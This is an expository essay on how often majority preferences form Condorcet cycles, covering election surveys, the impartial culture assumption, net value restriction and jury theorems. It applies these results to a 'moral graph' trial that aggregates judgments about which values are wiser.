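In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) assembled another 7,582 sets of rankings. Few of them record people's opinions. A "voter" may be a week of tennis rankings, a lap of a Formula 1 race or a measure of the quality of life in cities. Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 samples of 30 voters and 15 options from each of 12 datasets. Only 1.3% of the samples were single-peaked and 2.3% were single-crossing. Almost all of these came from weekly rankings of martial arts fighters, which change so little that the voters nearly agree. Even removing up to 23 of the 30 voters made only half of the samples single-peaked.

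People's opinions also seem to be single-peaked only rarely. Boehmer and Schaar cite an analysis of Netflix data in which 0.03% of elections with three or four options were single-peaked. They also cite a study of two sets of Irish votes from 2002, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 voters. Making either set single-peaked would have required removing over 95% of the voters.

Large groups almost always fail an exact test, because one unusual ranking can break the structure. Suppose 99% of people have rankings that fit a particular line. The chance that the rankings of 500 randomly chosen people all fit it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

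### How often majorities form cycles

The largest recent study of national elections, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), found almost no cycles. It used surveys of 424,413 people after 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings.

In the 212 parliamentary elections, no cycle prevented there being a Condorcet winner. A cycle did prevent it in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, but that cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They also looked for cycles below the winner and found that five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed one.

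Many respondents did not rate every party, and the main analysis placed unrated parties last. This could have made respondents appear to agree more than they did, but giving those parties their median rating instead made no real difference to the number of cycles.

Earlier research found a few possible exceptions. Barbaro and Kurella consider a cycle likely in only two of the elections that others had studied, Denmark's in 1994 and the United States' in 2016. *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2016) suggests that Republican voters in 2015 may also have had cyclical preferences among Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker.

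Votes in real elections mostly agree with the surveys. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in every election in a dataset covering nearly all Scottish council elections from 2012, 2017 and 2022. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) reports that in all but 18 of 1,079 elections for several seats, the seats could be filled with candidates who each beat everyone left out.

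Online polls lack a Condorcet winner more often. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free website where anyone can set up a vote, and 26% of them had no Condorcet winner. Some of these polls may contain ties instead of cycles, since a poll with only two voters has no Condorcet winner if their favourites differ. But cycles are also much more common in small groups of voters, according to research cited in *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018).

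A small group's majority ranking is more likely to be wrong than to contain a cycle. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, drew random groups from eight national surveys in the United States, Germany and France. Among groups of 20 people from a 1996 American survey, fewer than 1% had a cycle, but 13% put the wrong candidate first, and only 58% matched the full survey's ranking of all three candidates. Close contests need far larger groups. Even groups of 2,000 from a 1976 German survey had practically no cycles but picked the wrong winner about 19% of the time.

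The moral graph trial had only about 15 to 21 votes for each pair of values, so its designers should worry about wrong arrows at least as much as about cycles.

### When every ranking is equally likely

Theorists long expected cycles to be common because they often assumed that every possible ranking was equally likely, an assumption called the impartial culture. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) explains that, with three options and a very large group, this assumption implies a cycle 8.8% of the time. If that rate applied to the 8,099 sets of three in the election surveys, we would expect about 710 cycles instead of the five observed. If ties were allowed and all 13 possible rankings were equally likely, we would still expect about 450.

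The predicted rate of cycles rises quickly with the number of options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for people's preferences between AI answers, under an assumed distribution of those preferences. The proof divides the answers into separate groups of three. Each group has at least a fixed, positive chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that no group contains one shrinks towards zero as the number of groups grows.

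The same method can be applied to the 85 values in the trial's graph, which can be divided into 28 separate groups of three, with one value left over. If all rankings were equally likely, the chance that no group had a cycle would be 0.912²⁸, or about 8%. A large population that judged every pair would therefore produce at least one cycle at least 92% of the time. These percentages are calculated from the assumption that all rankings are equally likely, not from cycles counted in anyone's answers.

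The assumption is a poor guide because it makes every pair of options exactly tied in the population. Chance then decides which option wins each majority, however large the sample. By contrast, if 51% of the population preferred A to B, a large enough sample would almost certainly show a majority for A.

Tsetlin and colleagues prove that, for three options and very large samples, the impartial culture produces the most cycles of any population whose own majority relation is transitive. If even one of the three pairs is not tied in such a population, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the sample grows. In *Behavioural social choice*, Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues call the impartial culture a "knife-edge" assumption because tiny changes to it overturn its predictions.

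Some tiny changes make cycles more likely instead. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) shows that if the three rankings in Condorcet's example are each slightly more common than the other three, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the group grows. List argues that this case is less typical, partly because it needs several conditions to hold at once and partly because observers so rarely find cycles.

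These findings are also less reassuring for small groups. In an example based on one by Tsetlin and colleagues, just over half the population ranks three options A-B-C, and the rest divide equally between B-C-A and C-A-B. The population's majority ranking is A-B-C, with A only just ahead of C. A random panel of 15 people could easily put C ahead of A, and would produce a cycle about 47% of the time. A large enough sample would almost never produce a cycle.

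### Opposite rankings cancel out

Sen's value restriction fails if even a few people hold the wrong combination of rankings. Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, in *Behavioral Social Choice*, found that every possible ranking had many supporters in national surveys, which violates all the usual domain restrictions. Majority preferences were still transitive in nearly all their analyses, and the few exceptions gave no strong evidence of a cycle.

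They explain this by counting how many people hold each ranking. Someone who ranks three values C-F-D disagrees on every pair with someone who ranks them D-F-C. Together they add one vote to each side of every comparison, so removing them both leaves the margins unchanged. If we remove all such pairs of people, the only people left are the surplus who hold the more common of two opposite rankings. Net value restriction requires only this surplus, not the whole population, to meet Sen's condition.

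Suppose 99 people rank curiosity (C), family environment (F) and discipline (D).

| Ranking | People | Opposite ranking | People | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-F-D | 23 | D-F-C | 14 | 9 for C-F-D |
| C-D-F | 19 | F-D-C | 12 | 7 for C-D-F |
| D-C-F | 18 | F-C-D | 13 | 5 for D-C-F |

Sen's original condition fails because people hold all six rankings. But nobody in the surplus ranks family environment first, so it meets the condition. Majorities prefer curiosity to family environment by 60 to 39, curiosity to discipline by 55 to 44, and discipline to family environment by 51 to 48. The group therefore ranks curiosity first, discipline second and family environment third.

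If seven people now switch from C-D-F to F-D-C, the surplus becomes nine people for C-F-D, seven for F-D-C and five for D-C-F, which are the three rankings in Condorcet's example. The majority preferences then form a cycle, with curiosity beating family environment by 53 to 46, family environment beating discipline by 55 to 44, and discipline beating curiosity by 51 to 48.

List gives the exact rule for an odd number of people and three options, and credits it to Nicholas Miller. A cycle occurs if the surplus consists of Condorcet's three rankings, or their three opposites, and each makes up less than half of the surplus. If one ranking makes up more than half, the group's verdicts follow that ranking. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman call this a net preference majority in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority* (2003). When everyone ranks the options without ties,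 majority verdicts are transitive only if the surplus has a net preference majority or meets net value restriction.

The theory has some empirical support, since Regenwetter and colleagues found transitive majorities in four American election surveys that all violated Sen's original condition. But for three options, the theory nearly restates what it means to have no cycle, and it doesn't explain why the surplus should have the right structure.

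Political ideology is a likely reason cycles are rare in elections. Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left–right scale, and were less likely to rank a centrist party last than the parties on either side. This pattern is approximately single-peaked. List and colleagues simulated a million sets of rankings and found that cycles became less likely as more of the rankings were single-peaked along the same line.

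The 2017 Dutch election shows how this prevents cycles even when the contests are close. Among the 938 people surveyed, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so reversing both close results would have created a cycle. But only about 5% of respondents held the one strict ranking that opposes both results, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and the centrist D66 last. Other voters opposed at most one of the two results, so random variation was very unlikely to reverse both at once.

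Cycles were rare even though voters usually differed along more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella needed two dimensions to describe the ratings in 34% of elections and three in another 49%. This is encouraging for the moral graph, because one dimension probably can't describe all the ways people disagree about values. It also suggests that, in practice, cycles can be rare without the symmetrical populations that exact theorems require in several dimensions, at least for choices among a few familiar parties.

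### Many judges of one truth

Cycles may also be rare because people are trying to perceive the same thing. Condorcet showed that if each member of a jury is independently more likely than not to reach the correct verdict, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes such results as the technical core of arguments that democracy tends to make good decisions.

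*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends Condorcet's theorem from two options to many. Each person only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any other. With three options, a 40% chance of choosing the correct one and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others is enough. In a large group, the correct option will almost certainly win the most first-choice votes and beat every other option in a pairwise vote.

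Suppose there is a true order of values by wisdom, and each judge has a 60% chance of getting any pair right, independently of everyone else. A majority of 15 judges is wrong if seven or fewer are right. The chance of this is 21.3%, the sum of C(15, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(15 − *k*) for *k* from 0 to 7, where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 15. If *e* is the chance that the majority is wrong about a pair, and errors on different pairs are independent, the majority's verdicts on the three pairs among three values form a cycle with probability *e*(1 − *e*). The same formula applies to three answers from one unsteady person.

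| Judges for each pair | Majority wrong on one pair | Cycle among three values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% |
| 15 | 21% | 17% |
| 51 | 7% | 7% |
| 101 | 2% | 2% |
| 501 | less than 0.001% | less than 0.001% |

In the table, cycles with 15 judges are about twice as common as the 8.8% predicted for a very large group in which all rankings are equally likely. The 8.8% figure assumes that each person ranks all three options consistently, whereas the table treats the verdicts on the three pairs as unrelated. The table's assumption is closer to the moral graph trial, where different people often judged different pairs.

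More judges can eliminate cycles without making the group more accurate. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority of a large group would get every pair wrong, and its verdicts would form a consistent ranking that reverses the correct one. Goodin points out that, on Condorcet's assumptions, we can infer from a vote of 60% to 40% that the average voter is right either 60% or 40% of the time, but not which. So even a moral graph with no cycles could have its arrows pointing in the wrong direction.

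### Is there a fact about which value is wiser?

The moral graph's definition of "wiser than" gives some reason to think so, because whether a value counts as wiser depends on whether someone still needs the old one. Researchers could follow parents who have moved from discipline to curiosity and see whether they return to discipline when motivation is the problem. What they found would not depend on how many people had voted for curiosity.

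In the experiment in which people sorted moral reasons from "simplistic" to "wise", group averages followed Kohlberg's order much more closely than individual rankings did. This also fits the idea that the participants were imperfect judges of one truth, but it could happen if they had learned the same ideas about what sounds wise.

The case against a single fact is stronger for some pairs than others. If curiosity and family environment are on a par, neither is wiser, so there is no correct arrow to find. The answer may also depend on whose need we consider. One parent may be able to give up discipline altogether, while another, with the same aims but a less predictable life, may still need it. A majority could then tell us what suits most people, but the minority would not be mistaken.

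A 60–40 vote could result from shared uncertainty or from two groups with settled but opposite opinions. Asking the same people again would help show which. If everyone answered independently each time with a 60% chance of being right, a person's two answers would match only 52% of the time, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that only 14% of answers to moral dilemmas changed sides after about a week, which suggests that most moral disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Those differences could still be mistakes, since a person can misunderstand a situation in the same way twice, but anyone using the common-truth model would then need a reason to expect more people to be right than wrong.

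### Do judges make independent mistakes?

The trial's participants answered separately and never discussed the values, so nobody could follow a persuasive speaker. They also had different experiences of parenthood, religion and abortion. If one person misjudged discipline because of a harsh teacher, someone else might have had a kind one.

But people can make the same mistake without meeting. Everyone who read a story about the same pair may have seen the same persuasive details, and participants from the same country may share assumptions they rarely notice. Because one story can mislead many readers at once, adding readers does not add independent evidence about it.

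Suppose 80% of stories are helpful and 20% are misleading. Judges are right 65% of the time after a helpful story and 40% of the time after a misleading one, so on average they are right 60% of the time. With 15 judges for each pair, the majority is wrong about 25% of the time, only slightly more than the 21% for independent judges. But with 501 judges for each pair, the majority is wrong 20% of the time instead of almost never, because a large group almost always reaches the wrong verdict after a misleading story.

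These errors can also produce cycles. If the stories for different pairs mislead people independently of one another, the chance of a cycle among three values stays at about 16% however many people vote. If the same bias affects every story, the result could be a consistent but mistaken ranking.

Several separately written stories for each pair would reduce the effect of any one bad story. They would do less to correct assumptions the writers share, especially if the same language model writes all of them. Recruiting participants from several countries might reduce the effect of a shared culture, but participants could also disagree because different values serve people better in different societies.

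### What cancelling would require of a moral graph

Cancelling opposite rankings is a safer basis for a moral graph than the common-truth model, because it doesn't require that there be a fact about which value is wiser or that people judge independently. Regenwetter and colleagues explicitly allow people to influence one another, since the result depends on how many people end up with each ranking.

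Cancelling opposite rankings would also make balancing values useful in more cases, because some people could rank them last. Net value restriction allows this if, for each ranking that puts the balancing value last, at least as many people hold the exact reverse, which puts it first. For the Christian girl considering an abortion, suppose 10 people rank encouraging her own choice first, finding wiser people second and the balancing value last. They cannot cause a cycle if at least 10 others hold the reverse ranking. The same applies to people who rank finding wiser people first and encouraging her own choice second, if at least as many others hold the reverse of that ranking.

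Values that appeal to both sides could therefore have the same role as centrist parties in elections. But voters have years to learn where parties stand, while participants in the trial first encountered most of the values in a short story. Nobody knows whether the surplus in their judgments would have a similar structure.

A small study could test this for three values at a time. Researchers could ask a few hundred people to rank the values in one context, count how many hold each of the six possible rankings, and cancel each ranking against its reverse. Repeating this for many sets of three would show how often Condorcet's pattern remains. The researchers should include some sets in which no value seems to balance the other two, since those are most likely to produce a cycle.
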